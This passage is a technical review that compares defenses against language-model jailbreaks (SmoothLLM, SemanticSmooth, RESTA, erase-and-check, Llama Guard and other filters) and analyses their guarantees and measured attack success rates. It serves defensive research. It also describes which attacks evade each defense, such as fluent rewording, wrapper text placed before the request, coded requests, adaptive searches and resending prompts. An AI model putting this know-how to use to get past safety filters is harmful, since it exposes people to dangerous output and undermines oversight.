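To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is a request followed by a suffix, and that the suffix is "k-unstable". This means that the attack fails if k or more characters of the suffix change, and still works if fewer do. The rest is counting. Suppose that the prompt has m characters, of which mₛ belong to the suffix, and that the defense changes M characters in total. Then

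α = Σ [C(mₛ, i) · C(m − mₛ, M − i) / C(m, M)] · βᵢ, summed over i from k to the smaller of M and mₛ.

The fraction is the chance that exactly i of the chosen positions lie in the suffix. βᵢ is the chance that at least k of those i characters change, since a random replacement occasionally matches the original. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(mₛ, i) belongs, so the probabilities don't add up to one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, use the right count.

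GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. For a prompt of that size, the corrected formula gives these values with swaps and ten copies:

| k | α at q = 5% | Vote succeeds | α at q = 10% | Vote succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | over 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.01 | about 0% | 0.79 | 99% |

At q = 5%, the defense changes eight characters, and on average between four and five of them land in the suffix. An attack that breaks after two changes will almost certainly fail, while one that still works after seven will almost always get through. Raising q restores the guarantee but also garbles everything else the user wrote.

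Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real attacks have such a threshold, using GCG and PAIR prompts on the 7B versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. They found no threshold; the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted the curve 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, so about 1.3% of attacks would survive any number of changes. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and leveled off higher. They attribute this to PAIR working through meaning, whereas GCG depends on an exact string.

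Their replacement assumption, "(k, ε)-unstable", allows an attack to keep working with probability up to ε after k or more changes. A provider would measure the curve for its own model, choose an acceptable ε and read off k. For GCG on Llama 2 and ε = 5%, this gives k = 6. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it covers only attacks that resemble those measured, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that each model and attack needs its own fit. They also still model an attack as a request plus a suffix, which is not how PAIR works.

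Both versions of the guarantee share another weakness, because an average can hide large differences between attacks. Suppose that a single random alteration defeats an attack 90% of the time on average. If the rate is 90% for every prompt, a vote over ten copies stops 99.99% of attacks. If instead alteration always defeats nine prompts in ten and never defeats the tenth, the vote stops 90%, however many copies it uses. Fluent attacks could easily produce this second pattern.

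### Why readable text need not be fragile

Models read misspelled text well, so altering 5% of the characters in a role-play scenario leaves the scenario intact and the request inside it readable. Wrapper and rewriting attacks also have no suffix for k to apply to. If the whole prompt is treated as the suffix, the number of character changes k needed to destroy its meaning may well exceed M, the number the defense makes. In that case, the sum for α has no terms and the guarantee is zero.

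A guarantee of zero means that the mathematics doesn't ensure any protection, though the attack may still fail. Before looking at their results, Pratap and colleagues used this guarantee to predict that if alterations rarely affect a semantic jailbreak, the vote would reproduce what the undefended model does, no matter how many copies it uses.

SmoothLLM's effect on readable suffix attacks such as AdvPrompter is harder to predict, because the suffix may work through its meaning and so tolerate typos. Besides PAIR, Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on three suffix attacks, but all three rely on strings found by automated search.

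### Results against GCG

With no defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests on Vicuna-13B and 51% on Llama 2-7B. SmoothLLM with swaps and more than six copies brought both rates below 1%. Robey and colleagues also tested suffixes built on Vicuna against commercial models, and success was again below 1% with the defense. The defense had less room to improve results there because the undefended rate was only 29% on GPT-3.5, 25% on PaLM-2, and under 6% on GPT-4 and two Claude models.

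Even a two-copy vote with swaps at q = 10% cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. With patches, the rate on Vicuna was still 40%.

These figures seem inconsistent with the paper's evidence on single alterations. Robey and colleagues report that altering 10% of a suffix once lowers GCG's success rate below 1%. A two-copy vote fails only if both copies give a harmful answer, so GCG should succeed even less often against it. The discrepancy may arise because SmoothLLM garbles the request as well as the suffix. At q = 20%, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the keyword judge counted that reply as a jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal.

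### Results against PAIR

The clearest figures for PAIR come from a comparison on JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of 100 harmful requests, with N = 10 and q = 5%.

| Defense | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% | 53% |
| Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% | 36% |
| SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% | 21% |
| SmoothLLM, stricter vote | 43% | 2% | 10% | 25% | 20% |

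On average, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success by 60% and the perplexity filter cut it by 32%. Robey and colleagues use these averages to show that SmoothLLM does much better on readable attacks. Excluding GPT-3.5 lowers the average reductions to 46% for SmoothLLM and 6% for the filter.

The GPT-3.5 result is odd because a perplexity filter shouldn't catch readable prompts. It barely did on the other three models, but on GPT-3.5 it lowered the attack success rate by 61 points. The PAIR prompts for GPT-3.5 may have contained unusual text, which would also make them easier for SmoothLLM to disrupt.

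Elsewhere in the paper, Robey and colleagues report a 29-fold reduction for PAIR on GPT-3.5, but the fall from 76% to 12% is about sixfold. For their headline results, they tried several values of N and q and reported the best combination for each model. A provider has to choose its settings before it sees the attacks, so the sixfold figure is the better guide.

### Why some PAIR prompts fail and others don't

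The last row of the table shows the results of a stricter vote that Robey and colleagues also tried, in which the verdict is "jailbreak" only if all ten copies produce one. If PAIR prompts were moderately fragile, this vote should have blocked far more of them. For example, a prompt with α = 0.3 gets past the majority vote 85% of the time but past the unanimous one only 3% of the time. On Vicuna, however, the success rate fell only from 47% to 43%, and on GPT-4 it stayed at 25%.

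The PAIR prompts that worked on the undefended Vicuna therefore seem to fall into two groups. About half still got a harmful answer in nearly all of their copies with 5% of the characters changed. The rest failed in at least half of their copies. The halved success rate is an average over these two groups, so adding more copies wouldn't reduce it much further.

This reading depends on what the stricter vote did. As Robey and colleagues describe it, the system returns the answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is "safe". For a working attack, that answer would be the harmful one the vote was supposed to stop. But GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 58% with no defense and zero with this variant, so the described procedure can't have produced the reported figures. The condition is probably reversed in the text.

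Some prompts in the fragile group may have failed because PAIR's original success with them was luck, as the paraphrasing results suggested. The vote asks the model for ten new answers, so a prompt that works only a third of the time would usually lose even if no characters changed. Running the vote with q = 0 would isolate this effect, but Robey and colleagues tested only values from 2% upward. Other prompts may depend on a short fixed phrase, such as an instruction about how the answer should begin, which a few wrong letters can spoil.

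The alterations may also have damaged the request itself. At q = 5%, an eight-letter word has about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one letter, and at q = 10% the chance is more than half. If a key word becomes unreadable, the model may give a vague answer or ask what the user means. Llama Guard would probably label that response safe, whereas the keyword list in the GCG tests could label it a jailbreak. Such responses would therefore make SmoothLLM look better against PAIR and worse against GCG. Having someone read the responses would show how often this happened.

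### What it costs on harmless prompts

The alterations can also damage harmless requests. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. With 20 copies and q = 5%, patches lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues cite these figures as an example of the better trade-off that patches tend to offer.

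Swaps reduce accuracy about twice as much, leaving Llama 2 at 64.3% and Vicuna at 66.1%. Since guessing would score 50%, Llama 2 lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The attack success rates below 1% for GCG on Vicuna and Llama 2 came from swaps, not from the version of the defense with the modest loss of accuracy. Using fewer copies makes the loss worse. Llama 2 scored 55.1% with only two, so the two-copy setting, which needs less compute and did well against GCG, is a poor one for ordinary users.

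Robey and colleagues describe the scores on two other tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, as particularly close with and without the defense. But both models scored near chance on ToxiGen even without the defense, so their scores had little room to fall. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, swaps lowered Llama 2 from 33.8% to 24.8%, about what guessing would give.

The damage also limits how far a provider can raise q to stop sturdier attacks. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that heavy character noise makes the model useless before it yields a meaningful guarantee. The calculation for k = 8 is consistent with this, since stopping an attack that sturdy already requires q = 10%.

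The stricter vote was partly meant to avoid this drawback by answering the user's original prompt. Robey and colleagues found that it matched the undefended model at every level of q on a test of instruction following.

SmoothLLM also has to generate N answers to every prompt, so the amount of computation grows with N. The added delay can be small if the hardware processes the copies together. On Vicuna, ten copies took 4.2 seconds per prompt and two took 3.7.

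Robey and colleagues consider this efficient compared with GCG, which needs about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes or more to produce one suffix. The comparison is less favorable for fluent attacks. Robey reports in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), that a successful PAIR search takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents on average. The provider also has to run the extra copies for every harmless prompt, an expense the attacker doesn't have.

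### Later tests

Lin and colleagues retested SmoothLLM in 2026 as a baseline for their own voting defense. They used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. They also measured how often the model met explicit requirements in ordinary instructions, such as writing only in lowercase. Each cell shows the result without SmoothLLM, then with it.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
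|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95% → 9% | 98% → 52% | 80% → 52% | 38% → 20% |
| Llama 2-7B | 49% → 1% | 12% → 6% | 31% → 24% | 37% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% → 12% | 32% → 24% | 60% → 53% | 62% → 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 34% | 64% → 56% | 63% → 44% |

PAIR's success rate on Vicuna again fell by nearly half, as in the original test. On GPT-3.5 it fell much less than in the earlier test, which supports the suspicion that the earlier prompts were unusual. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by only seven or eight points on three of the four models. SmoothLLM also severely impaired ordinary use. Three models followed about half as many instructions as before, and GPT-3.5 followed almost a third fewer.

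On Qwen2.5, the newest of these models, SmoothLLM reduced even GCG's success rate only slightly. Without the no-attack rate, it's unclear how much of the remaining 12% was due to the suffixes. Lin and colleagues had an interest in beating SmoothLLM, and it might have done better with other settings. Still, their results for GCG on the two older models are close to those of Robey and colleagues, so they don't seem to have severely weakened the defense.

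Pratap and colleagues ran the most recent test, using their 100 public jailbreaks on six open models, with swaps, ten copies and q = 10%. With the defense, the average attack success rate rose slightly, from 13.3% to 15.2%. Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused everything with or without it. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 4%, and Granite 4.1's fell from 56% to 49%, which could easily be chance. These results fit the prediction that the vote would mostly reproduce the undefended model's behavior.

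Phi-4 is the exception, as its attack success rate rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters make the text unlike the prompts on which the model learned to refuse, so a model that was close to complying then complies. Retokenization had a similar effect on plain requests to Vicuna. The vote could also contribute, because it makes attacks that usually work more reliable. But with ten copies it can multiply a success rate by at most about 1.23, which would raise 24% to just under 30%.

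The rest would have to come from the altered characters or from chance. The rise is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest of 30 comparisons in the study, and Pratap and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. As a better test, they propose raising q to see whether the gap widens on models that are close to complying. Putting plain harmful requests through the vote would also help, since any rise there would show that the alterations weaken refusals.

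### Attacks designed for the vote

GCG needs gradients, which indicate how a small change in the prompt would affect the model's answer. SmoothLLM has none, because random sampling and a majority vote are not smooth functions of the prompt. Robey and colleagues first tried averaging the gradients over altered copies, but changing characters also changes the number of tokens, so the gradients no longer line up. They therefore searched for suffixes that worked against a version of SmoothLLM that alters tokens instead of characters. Those suffixes did no better against the real SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes.

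That is an adaptive test, but only for gibberish suffixes. PAIR needs only the target's replies, not gradients, so it can run against a model defended by SmoothLLM.

Lin and colleagues did this in 2026. PAIR's success rate under SmoothLLM rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna, from 6% to 8% on Llama 2, from 24% to 28% on Qwen2.5 and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5. All four rates stayed below the undefended ones, so the defense still stopped some attacks. The increases are small, and every PAIR rate in the study is a multiple of 2%, which suggests only 50 requests per model. A rise of four points would then be two requests. But all four rates rose, and PAIR wasn't built to exploit a vote.

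An attacker can also resend the same prompt, as with a paraphraser that varies its wording. A prompt with α = 0.7 gets past a ten-copy vote in about 5% of attempts, so 14 attempts give the attacker an almost even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. GCG suffixes are usually too fragile for resending to be worthwhile, but it may be worthwhile for a moderately sturdy readable prompt.

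## Voting over reworded copies and checking shortened ones

SmoothLLM's random typos spoil many ordinary prompts and still leave many readable jailbreaks intact. SemanticSmooth also votes over altered copies of the prompt, but it rewords them instead of adding typos, which can change much more of the text without making it unreadable. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt, runs a guard model on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the guard model flags any of them.

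### How SemanticSmooth works

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) make ten copies of each prompt and have the target model rewrite them. They use seven kinds of rewriting. Three change individual words, by correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense or substituting synonyms. Three rework whole sentences, by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating into French. The last reformats the prompt with headings and lists.

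The target model answers every copy, GPT-3.5 judges the answers, and the defense returns an answer that agrees with the majority, as SmoothLLM does.

A small network, the policy, reads each prompt and gives every rewriting a probability, and the defense draws the rewriting for each copy accordingly. Training adjusts the policy to maximize

E[−J(F(T(x′)))] + E[C(F(T(x)))],

where x′ is an attack prompt, x is a harmless one, T is the rewriting drawn and F is the target model. J is 1 if the model answers the attack and −1 if it refuses. C is 1 if the answer to the harmless prompt is correct and −1 if not. The training set was small, with 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and a collection of harmless instructions.

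### Results on three models

Ji and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The attack prompts came from searches against the undefended models. AutoDAN here means Liu and colleagues' wrapper attack. Each cell shows the attack success rate. The paraphrase and summary columns show results from a vote over ten copies, either all paraphrased or all summarized.

| Model and attack | No defense | SmoothLLM, swaps | Paraphrases | Summaries | Learned policy |
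|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 100% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 100% | 46% | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN | 100% | 56% | 52% | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 2-7B, GCG | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B, PAIR | 86% | 36% | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Llama 2-7B, AutoDAN | 76% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 92% | 60% | 50% | 34% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, AutoDAN | 58% | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

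The learned policy stopped more of the fluent attacks than SmoothLLM did on every model, but PAIR still succeeded on between a fifth and a little over a quarter of requests. The policy was trained partly on PAIR prompts, so this test favored it. It was not trained on AutoDAN's prompts, and it did about as well on them as a vote over summaries alone.

Voting seems to have contributed little to the results for paraphrases. On GPT-3.5, PAIR succeeded on 56% of requests and AutoDAN on 6% after a single paraphrase, compared with 50% and 4% after a vote over ten paraphrases. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases in both cases, so the vote was the main difference, and it changed the outcome for only three PAIR requests and one AutoDAN request.

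The published version of *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 requests and replaces AutoDAN with other attacks, including two sets of handwritten jailbreaks. The learned policy cut PAIR's success rate from 94% to 22% on Vicuna, from 83% to 27% on Llama 2 and from 76% to 7% on GPT-3.5. For one handwritten set, made up of publicly circulated role-play prompts, it cut the success rate from 43% to 10% on Vicuna and from 15% to 7% on GPT-3.5.

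### Why summaries help more than paraphrases

Summarizing the prompt was the most effective single rewriting against PAIR and AutoDAN on all three models, and reformatting it was second or close to second. Correcting the spelling hardly changes a well-written prompt, and with that defense PAIR succeeded 52% of the time on Vicuna and 60% on Llama 2.

A paraphraser is meant to keep an invented scenario, but a summarizer has to leave something out, and the scenario is usually easier to drop than the user's request. Ji and colleagues give this explanation for PAIR, but the summary in their printed example only trims the scenario, dropping the claim that crime is legal in the story's world while keeping the fictional character and the instruction on how the answer should begin. They told their summarizer to shorten the prompt, whereas Zeng and colleagues told theirs to extract the core request.

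When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it removed the gibberish suffix in only 17. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into readable instructions, such as a request for a certain tone, output format or programming language. People who saw one of the model's answers and two such paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to get some meaning from the gibberish. But a vote over paraphrases cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 12%, so stating that meaning in ordinary words usually wasn't enough to get a harmful answer.

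### Losses on harmless prompts, and the policy as a detector

The table shows the percentage of answers that met explicit requirements in ordinary instructions.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM, swaps | Summaries | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8% | 18.7% | 29.1% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2-7B | 44.7% | 14.3% | 25.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 38.3% | 42.5% | 58.7% |

The learned policy preserved most of the performance on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because it mainly chose spelling correction and verb tense changes for harmless prompts and used summaries and reformatting for attacks. Ji and colleagues attribute the larger loss on Llama 2 to its weaker ability to follow the rewriting instructions.

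The policy therefore works partly as an attack detector. If it misclassifies a jailbreak as harmless, it will mostly apply the light rewritings, which do little to fluent text. The harmless training prompts differed from those in this test but came from the same collection, so the policy may make worse choices for other kinds of instructions.

Adaptive attacks did better than replayed prompts in three of four cases. When Ji and colleagues ran the searches against models with the learned policy in place, AutoDAN rose from 26% to 42% on Vicuna and from 0% to 18% on Llama 2. PAIR rose from 20% to 34% on Vicuna but fell from 24% to 2% on Llama 2.

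The fall on Llama 2 is less reassuring than it looks, because PAIR succeeded on only 16% of requests with no defense in this second test, against 86% in the first. The two tests should be the same when there is no defense, so the first probably used prompts selected for success or allowed more attempts. The published version has the same gap, but its GPT-3.5 results are more worrying. Ji and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 22% of requests when it searched against the defense and on 7% when it didn't, even though its success rate with no defense was lower in the adaptive test.

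SemanticSmooth needs up to 30 model calls per prompt: ten to rewrite it, ten to answer and ten to judge the answers. On one graphics processor, Vicuna took an average of 51 seconds with SemanticSmooth's learned policy, 8 with SmoothLLM and 0.7 with no defense. With four processors, SemanticSmooth took 3.4 seconds. This was 15 times faster with only four times the hardware, so the faster set-up presumably also processed more copies at once.

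Fewer copies might do just as well. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a summaries-only version against attacks that encode a request to hide it from models that accept images. The combined attacks succeeded 81% of the time with five copies and 83% with ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, these attacks are not fluent jailbreaks.

### Newer models

Pratap and colleagues tested voting over seven reworded copies of each prompt on their six open models, using the same 100 public jailbreaks as for SmoothLLM. They predicted that every copy would keep the harmful intent, leaving the success rate at or above the undefended level. With the defense, the average success rate rose from 13.3% to 16.0%, with Phi-4 going from 24% to 32% and Granite 4.1 from 56% to 62.5%. Neither model's rise is statistically significant in a two-proportion test. Three of the other four models refused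 every prompt with and without the defense.

These results don't show the large reductions that Ji and colleagues measured on older models. If Pratap and colleagues applied each of the seven rewritings once, their set-up was closer to Ji and colleagues' version without a learned policy, which chose rewritings at random. PAIR succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna against that version, compared with 20% against the version with a learned policy.

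### Smoothing the numbers behind the text

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it uses for all later processing. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes RESTA, a defense that adds random noise to these numbers instead of changing the text. RESTA makes ten noisy copies of the user's prompt and chooses the answer by vote, one token at a time. At each step, the model predicts a next token for every copy, and the most common prediction becomes part of the answer for all ten.

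The vote covers only the first 20 tokens. After that, the model continues the answer from the original prompt without noise. Hase and colleagues rely on a model's tendency to keep refusing once it has begun to refuse. Voting only on the opening tokens limits the extra computation, and the defense needs no judge.

The GCG and PAIR results on Vicuna-13B use noise of strength σ that moves each embedding along its own direction. The last two columns show performance on ordinary instructions.

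| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 66% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50% | 60.5% | 44% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | – | 57.7% | 31% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30% | 50.3% | 28% |

RESTA did better than SmoothLLM against PAIR and harmed ordinary answers less. But with enough noise to stop nearly all GCG attacks, PAIR still succeeded 30% of the time, and the model lost about two-fifths of its ability to follow instructions. Hase and colleagues replayed prompts from a public collection and chose these noise levels from a wide range, so the results don't show how RESTA would do against a search run with the defense in place.

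### How erase-and-check works

Voting needs most of the altered copies to break the attack. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, which needs only one copy to do so.

The simplest version protects against text added at the end. It gives the guard model the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to d tokens. If the guard model flags any of these prompts, the system blocks the original.

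Suppose that a library's chatbot must not give away the endings of novels, and that its guard model flags the plain request "Reveal the ending of this novel." A user adds four words that happen to fool the guard model. Counting each word as a token, with d = 5, the checks run as follows:

| Words erased | Text the guard model reads | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reveal the ending of this novel for my book club | No |
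| 1 | Reveal the ending of this novel for my book | No |
| 2 | Reveal the ending of this novel for my | No |
| 3 | Reveal the ending of this novel for | No |
| 4 | Reveal the ending of this novel | Yes |

The fifth check recovers the exact plain request, so the system blocks the prompt. The same would happen with any four words at the end, whether they formed a sentence or nonsense.

The guarantee generalizes this example. If P is the plain request and α is the added text, then one of the shortened versions of P + α is P itself whenever α has at most d tokens. Over a collection of harmful requests,

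E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[guard(P)] for every α of at most d tokens,

where each term is the average share of prompts flagged. The detection rate under attack is therefore at least as high as the guard model's detection rate on plain requests.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker chose α, so no search can get around it, even if the attacker knows the whole defense. A provider can also calculate the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues got 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the guard model and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the task. The 100% comes from 120 requests in the same collection as DistilBERT's training data, so it may not hold for other kinds of requests.

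### When the request itself changes

Now suppose the library's user asks, "Which character is still alive on the last page?" Deleting words from this sentence never produces "Reveal the ending of this novel," so the guarantee doesn't apply. The guard model may still recognize the question, or a fragment of it, but the proof doesn't ensure that it will.

Rewriting attacks such as PAIR and PAP also change the harmful request itself, a case Kumar and colleagues leave to future work. But the guarantee fully covers a readable suffix attack if the suffix is short enough.

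Wrapper attacks put text in front of the request, which the simplest version never erases. Kumar and colleagues describe two broader versions for added text elsewhere in the prompt, and these need many more checks. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20 erased tokens, the counts are:

| Added text covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| One block at the end | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 1,811 |
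| Separate tokens scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

A wrapper with text on both sides of the request adds two blocks, so the number of checks grows roughly as (nd)², where n is the length of the prompt and d is the maximum length of each block. A 400-token role-play prompt with up to 200 added tokens on each side needs roughly six billion checks. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, even the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

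Checking only some of the shortened prompts is faster but gives up the guarantee. With 20-token GCG suffixes built to fool the small classifier, checking 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of attacks. If only the exact plain request triggered the classifier, that sample would have caught about 30%. Erasing part of a GCG suffix evidently often disables it, but this may not be true of readable text.

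### False alarms and fluent attacks

Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. For example, deleting words from the end of "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" eventually leaves "How do I shoot a", which a check could flag. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would produce at least one for about 19% of harmless prompts. Checks on similar texts tend to agree, so the actual increase should be smaller.

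Kumar and colleagues found false positive rates of 2 to 3% on harmless prompts they generated with ChatGPT. Ji and colleagues found much higher rates on two standard sets of instructions, using the target models as their own guard models. Erase-and-check flagged 18% and 20% of the prompts with Vicuna, and 25% and 27% with Llama 2. Most of these false alarms came from the models misclassifying the full prompts. A filter that used the same models without erasing anything flagged 11% and 12% with Vicuna, and 21% and 25% with Llama 2.

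Erase-and-check has no guarantee for rewritten requests, but it was the strongest defense against replayed fluent attacks in Ji and colleagues' first test. It cut PAIR's success rate to 10% on Vicuna, 0% on Llama 2 and 12% on GPT-3.5, and AutoDAN's to 2% or less. The guard models must have classified many of these prompts, or fragments of them, as harmful. The method's tendency to flag harmless prompts probably helped too.

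When AutoDAN searched with erase-and-check in place, its success rate rose from 2% to 60% on Vicuna and from 0% to 24% on Llama 2. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the tested version erased only up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, and AutoDAN puts its text before the request.

Pratap and colleagues erased 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt on newer models. The average attack success rate was 13.2% at all three levels, compared with 13.3% undefended. They took this as confirmation that no deletion uncovers a plain request in a semantic jailbreak. But the test is flawed, because the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%, which can't happen with a defense that only blocks prompts. Their version may have passed shortened prompts on to the target model, so the result is weak evidence about Kumar and colleagues' method.

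### Fragile attacks and recognizable requests

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check cover different attacks, because SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the attack being fragile and erase-and-check's depends on the guard model detecting the plain request. In the table, erase-and-check is assumed to remove up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt.

| Attack | SmoothLLM's guarantee | Erase-and-check's guarantee |
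|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix, 20 tokens | Applies if a few changed characters break it | Applies if the guard model flags the plain request |
| Gibberish suffix, 60 tokens | Applies if a few changed characters break it | Doesn't apply |
| Readable suffix, 20 tokens, that survives typos | Doesn't apply | Applies if the guard model flags the plain request |
| Reworded request that survives typos | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

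Of the two assumptions, fragility is also harder to check, because a provider can measure it only on attacks it already has, and the next attack may be less fragile. The provider can test in advance whether its own guard model recognizes plain requests, using as many as it likes. That test isn't enough for reworded requests, because the guard model has to recognize the harmful meaning in wording that an attacker chose to hide it.

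## Guard models that classify the prompt

A guard model can also work alone, reading the prompt once as the user wrote it. The system blocks the prompt if the guard model labels it unsafe. This method lacks the guarantee of erase-and-check, but it can work even when the attack isn't fragile and the plain request doesn't appear in the text. Its success depends on what the guard model learned to recognize, and developers have trained guard models to recognize quite different things.

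### Harmful content, jailbreak style and reasoning

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, compared six filters that cover the main kinds.

Llama Guard is a Llama language model that Meta fine-tuned on prompts and answers labeled against a list of harms such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. It labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, gives the category of harm. OpenAI's moderation API is an online classifier that does much the same job. OpenAI trained it on a broad set of harm categories, repeatedly added examples from real traffic, and generated artificial examples of harms that rarely appear there.

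Prompt Guard, also from Meta, classifies prompts by their style. It is a much smaller model, trained on a large collection of attacks. It gives each input separate scores for "benign", "jailbreak" and "injection" (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). InjecGuard is a similar classifier for injections. Its training data includes harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, so that the model does not learn to flag a prompt for those words alone.

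The third approach uses a general-purpose reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers and needs no training as a guard. Xin and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 whether the text described harmful behavior and used its yes-or-no answer as the label.

GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes how training Llama 2 on that pair would change certain safety-related parameters. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar changes, so GradSafe flags a prompt whose changes closely match them.

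Harmful content and jailbreak style can occur separately. A plain harmful request has only the content, and a well-known role-play prompt wrapped around a cake recipe has only the style. A classifier that detects harmful content should therefore do worse the more an attack disguises its request. A classifier that detects jailbreak style should do worse the less a prompt resembles the attacks in its training data, and a readable prompt can look very different from them.

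### Ten attacks against six filters

Xin and colleagues merged five existing collections, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran ten attacks, most of them on all seven target models: five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. The attacks did not take the filters into account, but in a side experiment TAP got through far more often when its search included the moderation API.

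The table shows the range of detection rates on the prompts across the target models. AutoDAN here refers to Liu and colleagues' wrapper attack.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Moderation API | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves it plain | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| AdvPrompter | Appends readable text | 67–75% | 92–95% | 98–99% |
| DeepInception | Sets it inside nested fiction | 62–73% | 87–90% | 92–99% |
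| AutoDAN | Surrounds it with evolved text | 38–54% | 61–76% | 96–100% |
| TAP | Rewords it | 60–71% | 63–87% | 96–98% |
| PAIR | Rewords it | 48–73% | 38–87% | 89–98% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewords it and sets it inside a task | 29–86% | 81–99% | 91–98% |
| DrAttack | Splits it into parts | 48–70% | 58–66% | 96–100% |
| CodeChameleon | Encodes it inside a coding task | 1–10% | 35–56% | 97–99% |
| "Adaptive" | Adds a template and a searched suffix | 86–100% | 99–100% | 100% |

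The o3 column leaves out Mistral-7B because the paper's figures for it conflict. In the main table, o3 flags 23% of AutoDAN prompts, but in a chart of the same test it flags 99%. The last row leaves out GPT-4o because most of the paper's GPT-4o entries for that row repeat those for ReNeLLM and look like a copying error.

A readable suffix does little to hide a harmful request from a content classifier. Compared with the plain request, AdvPrompter lowered Llama Guard's detection rate by only one to four points and the moderation API's by two to ten. The suffix leaves the request in plain words, and the classifiers evidently still respond to it. Paraphrasing did much worse against the same attack, with Llama-3-8B still answering 40% of the requests.

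Prompts that wrap or reword the request evade detection more often, though not uniformly. AutoDAN and DeepInception both leave the request intact inside other text, yet Llama Guard flagged at most 76% of AutoDAN's prompts and at least 87% of DeepInception's. How often a wrapped request evades detection therefore depends heavily on the surrounding text.

The detection rate for PAIR prompts depended most on the target model. Llama Guard flagged 87% of the prompts that PAIR produced against Mistral-7B, 67% of those against Llama 3.1 and 38% of those against GPT-4o. A target that refuses readily forces PAIR to disguise the request more thoroughly, which also helps the prompt get past the guard. A test that uses only weakly protected targets will therefore overstate how well a prompt classifier would work in front of a well-protected target.

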